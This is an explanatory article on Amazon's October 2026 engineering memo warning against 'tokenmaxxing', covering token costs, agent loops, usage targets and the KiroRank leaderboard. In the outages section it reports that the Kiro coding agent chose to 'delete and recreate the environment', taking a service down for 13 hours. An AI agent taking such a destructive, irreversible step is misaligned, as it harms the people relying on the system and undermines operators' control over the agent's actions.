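# Amazon's October 2026 role guideline for software engineers and its warning against "tokenmaxxing"

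## What are tokens, and what is tokenmaxxing?

On 27 October 2026, Amazon published a memo to its software engineers and their managers on how to use artificial intelligence at work and how to judge the resulting work. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terk Terkowitz (2026), a vice president and distinguished engineer in the company's stores division, urges engineers to learn AI tools as soon as possible. Terkowitz also asks them and their managers to measure the job by its long-term effect on customers, the business and the team, and warns in brackets that "tokenmaxxing is at odds with frugality". Osmonbekov (2026) reported the memo in Fortune the next day, in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*.

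Amazon employs thousands of programmers, whom it calls software development engineers, or SDEs. They report to software development managers, or SDMs. A role guideline is Amazon's internal description of what it expects from people in a given job, and the memo explains a new version of the SDE guideline.

### Tokens and their prices

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, such as a short word or a piece of a longer one. *Pricing*, the price list of Claude's maker Anthropic, puts the average English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Program code, file listings and error messages are also split into tokens.

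AI companies bill by the token and charge different rates for reading and writing. Input tokens are everything the model reads, including the user's request, the standing instructions, any files, and the conversation so far. Output tokens are everything it writes. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells for long coding jobs, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that output costs more because the model has to generate it one token at a time. Providers charge a much lower rate for cached input, which is text they have already processed and can reuse. OpenAI calculates a bill by multiplying the tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding up the results.

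Rates also differ between models. In OpenAI's price table for developers, a million input tokens cost $10 on GPT-6 Astra and $0.10 on GPT-6 Luna, and output prices differ by the same factor. Two engineers who use the same number of tokens can therefore have bills that differ a hundredfold.

### Why coding agents use so many

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task over many steps, reading files, writing code and running tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent, Codex, does this. The agent program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the computer it runs on, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is an instruction to use a tool, for instance to open a file. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the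 tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of rounds.

Someone who asks a chatbot why a function fails sends one prompt and gets one answer. An agent with orders to repair the function may list the files, open four of them, run the tests, edit a line and run the tests again, and at every step the model reads everything that came before. If the first prompt holds *C* tokens and each step adds *a* more, then step *k* reads *C* + *a*(*k* − 1) tokens, and a task of *n* steps reads

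*nC* + *a* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. There is a ceiling on any single prompt, because each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and carries on.

Bai and colleagues ran eight models as agents on 500 real bug reports from public software projects, four times each, and compared their token use with that of ordinary coding conversations. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat of several rounds and about 3,500 times as many as a single question and answer. Most of the extra tokens were input. The models date from 2025, so the exact multiples will have changed, but the loop that produces them is the same.

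The eight models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. For Kimi-K2, the difference was about two million tokens per task. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models had no reliable way to recognize a hopeless task and stop. The runs that used the most tokens also showed far more repeated viewing and editing of the same file. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) found related behavior in five models given problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. In unfamiliar languages the agents kept producing programs that would not compile, and they went on revising solutions that already passed.

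Engineers can control some of this spending. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that describing the work carefully cuts token use substantially on some tasks. Token use also varies by chance. When the same agent attempted the same bug four times in experiments by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest.

Engineers also run agents side by side, and an agent can start subagents to handle parts of a job. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a model that can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. According to The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026), a reprint of a March New York Times column, a student who drafts and revises an essay with a chatbot might use 10,000 tokens. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, estimated that a single agent running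 continuously uses 700 million tokens a week. The column also cites OpenAI figures showing that token use in Codex rose fivefold between the start of 2026 and March, while weekly users tripled. Tokens per user thus grew by about two-thirds in under three months.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to fix a bug. Its first prompt holds 20,000 tokens, and each step adds 2,000 more from the model's output and tool results.

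| Step | Tokens in the prompt | New tokens | Total read so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| 10 | 38,000 | 2,000 | 290,000 |
| 25 | 68,000 | 2,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 50 | 118,000 | 2,000 | 3,450,000 |

The agent reads 3.45 million tokens, more than two-thirds of them in the second half of the job. At the Opus 5.5 rate of $4 per million, that input costs $13.80.

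Caching removes most of the input cost. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the provider can reuse its earlier computation and process only the added text. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges extra to store text in the cache, at $5 per million tokens for five minutes of storage, but only $0.20 per million to read it back. In the example, the agent stores 118,000 tokens over the whole job for $0.59 and reads the remaining 3,332,000 from the cache for $0.67. The input now costs about $1.26, one-eleventh of the earlier figure. Output is extra with or without caching. If the model wrote 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each step, its 25,000 output tokens would add $0.50.

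The same input costs $27.60 without caching on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newer and more expensive model, at $8 per million tokens. With caching it costs about $1.85, assuming storage has the same 25 percent surcharge as on Opus 5.5.

These savings depend on an unbroken match. Bolin lists actions that break it, such as switching models or changing the set of tools mid-conversation. One such miss at step 50 would force the provider to reprocess all 118,000 tokens and add about $0.56 to the Opus bill, close to half of what the cached input cost for the entire job.

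Caching lowers the price but doesn't change the token count. The agent still reads 3.45 million tokens, about 97 percent of which it has read before. An engineer who could split the job into two independent runs of 25 steps, each starting from 20,000 tokens, would use 2.2 million tokens for the same number of steps and would fall in a ranking by raw tokens.

### Inputs, throughput and outcomes

Terkowitz distinguishes three kinds of measure. An input metric measures what goes into the work, such as tokens used or the share of engineers who have adopted AI tools. A throughput metric measures how much work gets done, such as the number of code changes or reviews. An outcome is the effect on customers, the business or the team.

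If an engineer uses an agent to repair a fault that makes some customers' payments fail, the tokens the agent consumes are an input metric. This includes output tokens, because "output" refers to the model's text, not to what the company gets from it. The code change and a colleague's review of it count toward throughput, and the outcome is that fewer payments fail. A manager can see the token count on a dashboard the same afternoon, but the drop in failed payments may take weeks to show and may have other causes, such as a quiet month or a repair by another team. Terkowitz says Amazon has sometimes fallen back on input and throughput metrics because of this difficulty.

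On the radio program behind WBUR's *Why the tech world is 'tokenmaxxing'*, the TechCrunch reporter Tim Fernholz compared using tokens to fueling a bus. A bus company wants its drivers to use the right amount of gasoline to get the bus where it has to go, and does not tell them to burn more. The comparison works for cost, but it leaves out that an employer might want higher consumption for a while because people cannot know what a new tool is good for until they try it.

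### Tokenmaxxing

Tokenmaxxing is using AI to raise one's token count, whether or not the work needs it. WBUR traces the internet slang suffix "-maxxing" from role-playing games, where players put all their resources into one tactic, to misogynist "incel" forums of the 2010s, where "looksmaxxing" meant working single-mindedly on one's appearance. Around 2021 the suffix spread to TikTok and Instagram, and people began attaching it to almost anything.

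Programmers were already using the word "tokenmaxxing" by March 2026, when the New York Times column introduced it to general readers as the name of an expensive status game. In early April, the technology publication The Information used it in a report on a token leaderboard at Meta. On 16 April, Orosz (2026) called the practice a "weird new trend" in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, and predicted that it would not last because it was so wasteful.

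By summer the word had become a criticism. Quartz's *The tokenmaxxing hangover* reports that developers could see what their habits cost after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot switched to billing by usage on 1 June; one posted a bill that had jumped from about $50 to $3,000. On 27 July O'Toole (2026), in *Words*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, noted a Wall Street Journal article about companies that had rewarded tokenmaxxing a few months earlier and were now "thrift-maxxing". The next day, three months before Amazon's memo, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that costs were rising at such workplaces without a matching rise in productivity.

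"Tokenmaxxing" often refers both to heavy token use that the work calls for and to heavy use meant to be seen by others. The Inquirer defines it as maximizing the use of tokens, which would include an engineer with a large job and good reason to put twenty agents on it. Most of the self-described tokenmaxxers in The Star's reprint were building or maintaining large, complex software with agents in parallel, and they generally said the tools made them more productive. Some also said that heavy use was a way to show bosses and colleagues that they were keeping up, and an engineer can have both motives for the same agent run.

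Deliberate waste is easier to identify, at least when people admit to it. A Microsoft engineer told Orosz they had asked an AI system questions that the documentation already answered, which was slower but used more tokens. The engineer also had the AI build throwaway prototypes of features nobody intended to develop, and gave agents work that would have been faster to do by hand. The engineer was fairly new at the company and did not want to look like someone who "uses too little AI". An engineer at Salesforce said developers there had agents build products unrelated to their jobs. Osmonbekov notes that Amazon employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb an internal leaderboard called KiroRank. These accounts come from a few people, most of them anonymous, and do not show how common the behavior was.

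A token total cannot distinguish between these cases. The agent in the worked example reads 3.45 million tokens whether it fixes the payment system or builds a prototype that gets thrown away, and an agent stuck in a loop can use as many by accident. Shopify, an e-commerce company that built a token leaderboard in 2025, also checks how the tokens are used. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Orosz that he asks the heaviest users what they are working on, and that the company automatically cuts off access when someone's spending spikes within a day. The engineer can restore it if the spike was intentional. The cut-offs caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in Shopify's own infrastructure. Thawar learned more from seeing who had the highest cost per token than from seeing who had spent the most overall, because the people with expensive tokens turned out to be doing in-depth work.

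## What does Amazon's memo say?

In the memo of 27 October, Amazon's engineering leaders first explained how they had changed the role guideline. They then tried to give the company's thousands of engineers, and their managers, general advice on what counts of AI usage are good for. Shopify's head of engineering, by contrast, could question the heaviest users of AI one by one.

### The introduction, the memo and the guideline

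Amazon's web page has two texts. The first is a short introduction for outside readers, signed "Terk", in which Terkowitz explains where the guideline came from. Engineering leaders from across the company, including Distinguished and Senior Principal Engineers (two of its most senior technical ranks), met to reaffirm what it means to be an SDE. They drew on observations of Amazon's most successful SDEs, which can show what those engineers have in common but not whether less successful ones do the same things.

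The introduction also says that Amazon published the internal letter because it believes its vision of the SDE role can be a model for its customers. Some of those customers buy Amazon's AI coding tools, so the company has a commercial interest in how other employers see an engineer's job.

The memo itself opens "Dear SDEs and SDMs", and its writers call themselves "we". Osmonbekov and several other reporters name Terkowitz as the author. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, an article for the trade magazine Human Resources Director, credits Terkowitz only with the introduction. Amazon's page fits Tilo's version better. Terkowitz has the only byline, but presents the text as "a memo shared with software engineers across Amazon" without claiming to have written it. Neither Osmonbekov nor Tilo names another signatory. In one passage, "we" covers the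 company's Senior Principal and Distinguished Engineers, so it is safest to credit the memo to Amazon's engineering leaders as a group, which includes Terkowitz, a distinguished engineer.

Press reports also tend to treat the memo and the guideline as one document. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) attributes several sentences from the memo to the guideline. The memo is a letter about the guideline, and the reporters who quote at length quote only the letter and its introduction. The public therefore knows the guideline's principle but not its wording, and it is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon can read it.

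### Whether a job description should mention AI

The leaders begin by asking how much attention the guideline should give to AI. Until then, Amazon had tried to keep particular technologies out of these documents because its businesses and its engineers' work vary so much. It kept to that approach for two decades as engineers adopted cloud computing (renting computing power over the internet), microservices (many small, separate programs that do the work of one large one), and serverless computing (where a provider manages the machines that run the code).

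Senior engineers debated at length whether AI was different from earlier technologies, and the memo says it is. The leaders think AI is changing software engineering faster and more fundamentally than those technologies did, and even changing what software engineering is. They also think it is still early. They say engineers who have not yet brought AI into their daily work should do so as soon as possible, and those who have should keep looking for better ways to use it. They are "certain" that AI will be at the center of engineering practice, whatever the best practices turn out to be.

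The leaders took that as a reason to leave AI skills out of the guideline. They write that any definition of good AI-assisted engineering would probably look outdated within a year and could slow Amazon down by "freezing our engineering practices in amber". For example, a guideline from early 2025 might have praised engineers for checking each line that an AI tool suggested, which would be of little help to someone who now directs twenty agents at once.

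The leaders therefore based the guideline on what they expect to stay the same, the impact of an engineer's work on customers, businesses and teams. They cite a 2012 interview in which Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, spoke with its founder, Jeff Bezos. Bezos said that people often ask what will change in the next five to ten years but very rarely ask what won't, even though the answer to the second question matters more.

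Amazon appears to have treated AI in the guideline much as it treated the cloud, and to have put its advice about AI in the covering letter. An engineer who knew only the principle of impact might think AI tools were optional, but the letter rules that out.

### Why the leaders distrust usage counts

The leaders believe the best way to judge impact is "to measure, and be measured by, long-term outcomes". These outcomes are slow to appear and hard to isolate, so Amazon has sometimes tracked tokens, AI adoption, code changes and reviews instead.

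The memo says, "We are all aware of how deeply flawed these metrics are," and the main flaw it names is that they are "disconnected from what matters". Even when nobody games the numbers, a team can make and review 200 code changes in a week without a single customer noticing a difference.

The leaders also see a danger in managers using a count "as a target instead of a measure". In each of their two examples, the target works against one of Amazon's leadership principles, the company's published values.

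Tokenmaxxing raises costs and so conflicts with Frugality, the principle of getting more done with less. Measuring lines of code encourages complexity, which conflicts with another principle, Invent and Simplify. Suppose an engineer replaces 400 lines of code with 40 that do the same job. The program is easier to understand and repair, but measured by lines of code, the engineer's output is negative. A colleague who writes 400 lines where 40 would do looks productive by the same measure, and a coding agent can write those 400 lines in a minute or so.

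The leaders don't list lines of code among the measures Amazon has used, so they may have chosen lines of code as a familiar example. They don't describe any particular harm from turning adoption rates, code changes or reviews into targets, but an engineer could, for example, split one change into five or open an AI tool once a week to count as a user.

The leaders rely on engineers to prevent such behavior. They believe the community's "strong ownership and focus on delivering results" will help Amazon avoid the harm. The phrase recalls two more leadership principles, Ownership and Deliver Results. This part of the memo contains no supporting rule, such as a ban on rankings or a limit on spending.

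### Why they still use the counts

The leaders also defend the input metrics. They have found that these metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and they expect this to continue for some time. In the explanation Tilo quotes, they say that the teams that have embraced AI the most, which Amazon calls frontier teams, are becoming more productive and delivering more, while teams and individuals "not adopting AI or increasing output metrics are falling behind".

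The memo concludes that it is "appropriate" to use the metrics "with care and judgement" when engineers and managers think about their careers and their organization's performance. It adds that Amazon will "find better metrics and set smarter goals" in time.

A measure can rise and fall with a result without being directly connected to it. People carry more umbrellas on rainy days, so the number of umbrellas is a fair guide to the weather, but handing out umbrellas will not make it rain. According to the leaders, a high token count is often a sign that a team has learned to work well with AI, but it stops being one when people raise the count for its own sake.

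The evidence for the correlation is thin, however. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026) points out that Amazon gave no figures for the gains on its frontier teams. It is also unclear what the leaders compared. After calling outcomes slow to appear and hard to measure, they write of "outputs", which could mean benefits to customers or only the amount of software delivered. If they mean the amount delivered, they have found only a correlation between two flawed measures.

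The remark about falling behind has a similar gap. People who don't increase their output metrics will fall behind on those metrics, but the leaders give no evidence about whether those people's customers are worse off.

### The 10th and 90th percentiles

The leaders also advise managers to find out why people at the 10th percentile of AI adoption are not using AI effectively, and to check whether heavy use at the 90th percentile is producing matching gains in delivery.

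Reporters disagree about who is in the group. Osmonbekov says managers compare the AI users on their own teams. Tilo describes a comparison between teams, as does Sina's *重磅｜亚马逊更新工程师标准，AI领导力也要升级* (2026). The Sina piece is a Chinese commentary that goes through the whole memo and ends by advertising a course in AI leadership. A comparison between teams also fits the leaders' references to frontier teams.

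A director with 100 teams who looks at the lowest tenth finds ten teams, and can ask whether they share an obstacle, such as old code that agents handle badly. A manager with ten engineers who does the same finds one person, who may well take the question "Why don't you use AI more?" as criticism, even if the manager doesn't mean it that way.

Sina suggests that when use is low, a manager might find that people lack the skills, the tools don't suit them, or the work itself sets limits. The advice also means that heavy use earns no credit on its own. If a team triples its token use and delivers no more, its manager should notice. The leaders ask here about delivery rather than customers. Delivery is easier to see within a few weeks, but it is also closer to the throughput metrics they call flawed.

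According to Sina, the memo supports this part with a passage from Bezos's 2016 letter to shareholders. Bezos argued that good inventors and designers understand their customers deeply and study many individual cases rather than relying only on survey averages. The same reasoning applies to AI use. If half of a director's teams run agents all day and the other half never touch them, the average is moderate use, which describes none of the teams. The percentiles help the director choose which teams to visit, but the director still has to ask them what is happening.

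Published accounts of the advice do not specify how managers should measure adoption, and the choice would change how engineers rank. An engineer whose agent got stuck in a loop could rank near the top if managers counted tokens, but might be average if they counted days of use.

### What the leaders ask of engineers and managers

Amazon's leaders have also noticed, Sina reports, that people close to the product and the business tend to use AI and coding agents more effectively. As Amazon has grown, some engineers and managers have moved further from the product and the business. "We want to reverse this trend," the leaders write in the memo. They encourage engineers at every level to learn what customers need and where the product is going, and ask managers to build closer ties between their teams and the business.

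This matches the "Renaissance Developer" from the introduction, who combines AI tools with human judgment and knowledge of a field. Vogels described this kind of developer to reporters at Amazon's re:Invent conference in 2025, according to Computer Weekly. The approach could also make outcomes easier to see. An engineer who regularly talks to the merchants whose payments fail may hear within days whether a fix has worked, long before the result appears in the company's figures.

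The memo is more specific about managers and technical leaders, who must make sure that their teams use AI in ways that improve results for customers and the business. To do that, they need to know the tools first-hand "rather than relying on what you hear". As a test of this, a leader should have completed production work (work on software in real use) with AI tools, and should be able to describe one task where AI helped, one where it did not, and the reasons for that judgment.

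A manager could not pass this test by citing a usage count, because a total of fifty million tokens, for example, doesn't show which task went badly or why. Having to name a failure also helps prepare a manager to listen to engineers. A manager who has only seen the tools succeed may suspect that an engineer who reports a failure did not try hard enough.

The leaders link this to another leadership principle, Learn and Be Curious. According to Sina, they have observed that the managers who most influence AI use spend time learning about it themselves and set aside time for their teams to learn. Without that time, engineers would have to fit their experiments around their normal deadlines.

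In the memo's most widely quoted line, the leaders write that if current AI tools do not benefit someone's work, "that is a finding, not a failing". They say the engineer should record the reasons, share them with peers, take them to a manager and work on solutions. They add that someone who can explain where AI does not yet help "is demonstrating the judgement we are asking for".

This does not excuse anyone from trying the tools, because engineers have to use them seriously before they can explain where the tools fall short. "AI is no good for my work" would hardly count as an explanation. A useful finding might be that an agent's changes to a warehouse scanner's software passed every automated test but made the scanner too slow in six out of ten attempts. Other teams could check that result, and the tool's makers could act on it.

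The words "current" and "yet" also imply that such findings are temporary. A model released in January may do what its predecessor could not in October, so engineers would need to repeat their tests periodically, though the leaders do not say how often.

The guideline also does not explain how a manager should distinguish an engineer with a well-founded objection from one who is avoiding the tools. A week after the memo came out, the consultant Neely (2026) pointed out in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that both may have low adoption figures.

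### What the memo leaves out

Tilo notes that the memo does not say whether Amazon uses the metrics in formal performance reviews or promotion decisions. This may be the most important omission for engineers, because the leaders expressly connect the metrics with careers. Their sentence allows at least two readings. An engineer might look at the figures privately, see that colleagues are getting much more done with agents, and decide to learn from them, or a manager might take the same figures into a promotion meeting. A manager could claim to act with "care and judgement" in both cases, but an engineer would have a strong reason to push the number up only in the second.

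The memo also gives little help with measuring long-term outcomes, the standard its writers most want Amazon to use. They explain why this is hard but leave the better metrics for later. Until those exist, a manager who has to compare two engineers this year has the flawed counts and their own judgment, and decides how much weight to give each.

The leaders expect the SDE role to keep changing over the coming years as they learn more about AI's effects on Amazon's business and engineering. EconoTimes notes that they set no date for the next update. Tilo reports that they close by saying the importance of customer obsession and a long-term focus on delivering results will not change.

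### How the press reported it

Amazon's leaders warn about the cost of tokenmaxxing but do not claim to have measured how productive tokenmaxxers are. They do report rising productivity on the teams that have embraced AI the most. *Amazon Finds 'Tokenmaxxing' Lacks Productivity Gains* (2026), published on 28 October by the reader-driven technology site Slashdot, therefore misstates what they reported. Wasteful token use may well bring no gains, but Amazon's leaders did not report that as a finding.

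The text under the Slashdot headline does not support the headline either. It is an extract from Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, which makes the milder point that using more tokens is not the same as delivering more value.

Other headlines went nearly as far. *Amazon warns engineers just using more AI doesn't make them more productive* (Moore, 2026) and the French article *Amazon met en garde ses ingénieurs* both report that Amazon told its engineers that using more AI does not make them more productive. Fortune's headline said that using more AI "doesn't necessarily mean" doing better work, and "necessarily" makes it accurate, because the leaders think heavier use usually goes with better results but does not guarantee them. The French article's summary also says the memo went to Amazon's entire staff, but the memo's greeting is to SDEs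 and SDMs.

The leaders call the metrics deeply flawed because they are disconnected from what matters, and then call their careful use appropriate. Some reports made this criticism milder by adding a condition. Tom's Hardware says metrics become deeply flawed when they are disconnected from results, and EconoTimes calls them deeply flawed as "stand-alone measures of success". These milder versions are easier to reconcile with the leaders' approval of careful use.

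Kobie (2026), in *Our most prolific engineers*, took a headline from Terkowitz's introduction, where Terkowitz writes that neither the developer's role nor the output of Amazon's most prolific engineers "is defined by the use of AI". That quotation alone could mislead readers, because the memo also warns that people who do not adopt AI are falling behind.

Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, summed up the revised guideline as putting results for customers ahead of how much engineers use AI. That matches the leaders' own account of it. Tilo's headline fits the memo better, because it includes both the admission that the metrics are flawed and the decision that "they still count".

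## What happened at Amazon before the memo?

In the spring of 2026, Amazon wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week and tracked how many tokens they used. Some employees responded by inventing work for AI agents. At the end of May, five months before its engineering leaders published the memo, the company closed KiroRank, a leaderboard that had rewarded this practice.

### The 80 percent target

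Amazon released Kiro, an AI coding tool that it uses and sells, in July 2025. In November, two senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, signed an internal memo making Kiro the company's recommended tool for AI-assisted development. "We need your help," they told staff, according to The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Amazon had made Kiro more widely available to customers around the world a week earlier, so engineers who used it were also helping to improve a product.

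In the same memo, Amazon said it would not support any more AI development tools from other companies, according to Telecom Live's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*. Limits on Anthropic's Claude Code frustrated some developers. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* reports that Amazon later announced it would open Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to its staff.

The Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reports the target for developers but not when Amazon set it. Some managers were applying it to their own teams by early March 2026, when Bansal (2026) interviewed more than half a dozen current and former employees for the Guardian's *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*.

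Amazon's retail division had a separate goal, which counted teams instead of people. It wanted 80 percent of its more than 2,100 engineering teams to adopt what it called AI-native practices. About 60 percent had done so by February, which left the division roughly 420 teams short. People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates* takes these figures from a leaked document. The division also expected most teams to triple the speed of their software releases, and at least 25 teams to raise their output tenfold.

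According to the Financial Times, Amazon began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards early in 2026. The leaderboards gave engineers a reason to use more tokens than the weekly target required, because a single prompt was enough to meet the target, but using more tokens could raise their rank.

Managers had other ways to follow AI use. In February, The Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'* described a system called Clarity that showed managers which AI tools their staff used and how often they used Kiro. Bansal saw a different dashboard, where teams could look up their own adoption and depth of use. One engineer said the principal engineer on her team checked it every day.

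The retail document told managers to "set clear adoption and engagement targets", but it also cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some of the division's leaders therefore knew of this risk at least two weeks before the Financial Times reported that employees were inflating their counts.

Engineers complained about orders from above, unclear measures of success and having to report their own progress. According to People Matters, the division responded in part by replacing manual reports with automatic tracking. That saved engineers some paperwork, but an automatic log records activity without the engineer's explanation of its purpose.

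### Why the numbers felt important

Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Together the two rounds cut about one in twelve of the company's roughly 350,000 corporate jobs.

In June 2025, chief executive Andy Jassy told staff that productivity gains from AI would shrink the corporate workforce, and urged them to experiment with AI whenever they could. After the October layoffs, he said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and gave the company's culture as the reason. A separate Amazon memo on the same layoffs mentioned the need to adapt to "transformative technology". An employee who read all three statements could reasonably conclude that it was safer to be seen using AI.

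Denny, a software engineer in the retail business, told Bansal that people who did not "pivot" risked losing their jobs in the next round of layoffs. Denny said that managers' biggest question about any task was whether AI could do it faster, and that people had begun to use the tools for the sake of using them. One teammate announced that an agent had saved about a week of work on a feature. Denny looked at the code review and found dozens of comments from colleagues pointing out basic problems.

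In January 2026, Amazon also changed the performance reviews that help set pay. Angelo (2026), in *Amazon demands proof of productivity from employees, asking for list of accomplishments*, reports that corporate staff had to name three to five accomplishments, with specific examples of what they had delivered. They could include risks that had not succeeded. Earlier reviews had asked about interests and strengths.

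Angelo's account of the new form doesn't mention AI or tokens. Employees had to report results on the form, which should have given engineers a reason to ignore a leaderboard. But the form also made each person responsible for proving their own worth, in the same month as a large layoff.

At least some teams tied promotion more directly to AI. In reviews, Supply Chain Optimization Technologies asked employees how they had used AI to drive innovation, improve customers' experience or increase efficiency. The team had once asked only mid-level managers and above, but since July 2025 it had asked everyone with promotion prospects, The Asia Business Daily reports. Matt Taddy, an Amazon vice president, said the change was meant to base promotions on impact, efficiency and execution instead of the size of someone's organization. An engineer could answer well with one good example that used few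 tokens, but might still expect a high token count to help.

### Outages and AI-assisted changes

While Amazon was pressing its engineers to use more AI, reporters began linking some of its outages to AI tools. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December, and the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A tool that customers use to track their cloud spending was down for 13 hours.

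Amazon published a rebuttal, covered by GeekWire, that called the cause "user error, not AI error". The company said an employee had set up the access permissions wrongly and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. Both accounts could be true, since the permissions could have been wrong and the agent could also have chosen a destructive step. Amazon later required a colleague's review before anyone could access live systems.

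The retail site had more serious trouble in March, when four high-severity incidents occurred within a week. During one of them, shoppers could not check out for about six hours. Treadwell, whose organization runs the technology behind the store, devoted a weekly meeting on 10 March to the problem. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes the briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" in recent months. The factors it listed included "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of AI for which best practices and safeguards were "not yet fully established". According to Roytburg, someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from a document for the meeting before it was held.

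Amazon reportedly lost about 120,000 orders in a disruption in early March and 6.3 million in another a few days later. These are internal figures that Carbon6, a company that sells software to online merchants, repeats from Business Insider.

Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

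This reply is narrower than the briefing note's claim. It covers a few outages within about a week, while the note described a pattern over months. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code, as the wiki case shows. Amazon told The Register (*Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*) that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools, but released no data that would let outsiders check.

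The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about what changed afterwards. The newspaper reported that Treadwell's note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026). Roytburg reports that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store. Within a few weeks, engineers heard that they should use AI more and that some of its uses still lacked proper safeguards.

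### MeshClaw and the needless tasks

In the spring, Amazon began to widely deploy MeshClaw, an internal tool that let employees create AI agents. These agents could connect to employees' workplace software and act for them, for instance by sorting email, posting in the messaging app Slack or starting the release of new code. More than three dozen employees had worked on MeshClaw. They modeled it on OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own computers and that had become a sensation in February.

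An internal memo promoted MeshClaw as a tool that "dreams overnight to consolidate what it learned" and monitors releases while its user is in meetings. An agent like this can use tokens when nobody is working, which made it well suited to raising token counts.

On 12 May, the Financial Times reported that several Amazon employees said colleagues were having MeshClaw run unnecessary tasks to increase their token consumption. They blamed the pressure to adopt AI. "Some people are just using MeshClaw to maximise their token usage," one said. Others worried about security, because an agent with permission to act for its user could make mistakes in that person's name. Amazon said the tool helped thousands of employees automate repetitive tasks each day.

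The paper did not say how many people had padded their counts, and some of its sources described what colleagues did rather than their own actions. If the accounts are accurate, the behavior was familiar enough that several employees described it independently.

Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought the result was predictable. "You get the behavior that you create the incentive for," he told Roytburg (2026) for *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. But he also said that most people will not try something new without an incentive. On that view, Amazon had a reason to create an incentive but chose the wrong one.

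Amazon had been posting AI usage statistics for whole teams, but by the time the report came out, it let only employees themselves and their managers see an individual's figures. This reduced competition between colleagues, but it didn't help employees who worried about what their managers would think of their numbers.

### How KiroRank worked and how it ended

KiroRank stayed open for about two more weeks. Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* reports that the leaderboard scored staff on their Kiro activity, and Business Insider's *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026) describes it as a tracker of token use. Neither article gives the exact scoring formula.

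The leaderboard was linked to PhoneTool, Amazon's internal staff directory. Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026) reports that employees could earn PhoneTool awards, which are badges that appear beside a person's name. A high rank could therefore be visible to colleagues who never opened the leaderboard.

One employee told 404 Media, a technology news site, that cheating was trivial. The site withheld the details to protect its source, but said employees could automatically feed the AI tools an endless series of tasks unrelated to their jobs. The employee had started after hearing in a performance review that they were not using AI enough, and said that refining the method and maximizing the throughput "was the most fun I've had at work".

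Amazon shut KiroRank down on 29 May, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We may be flying blind’*. That week, Treadwell told employees that the leaderboard's creators had "good intentions" but that it had raised costs because people padded their token consumption. The published remarks include no figure for the extra cost. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," Treadwell said. According to HR Brew's *Amazon cautions employees against ‘tokenmaxxing,’ as companies grapple with growing AI costs*, Treadwell urged them to use AI to solve problems for customers and the business, and "to innovate". Human Resources Director reports that Treadwell also asked staff to stop concentrating on usage and build better products.

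Six months earlier, Treadwell had signed the memo asking engineers to use Kiro. The two requests are compatible, since a company can want its staff to use a tool and still object to pointless use.

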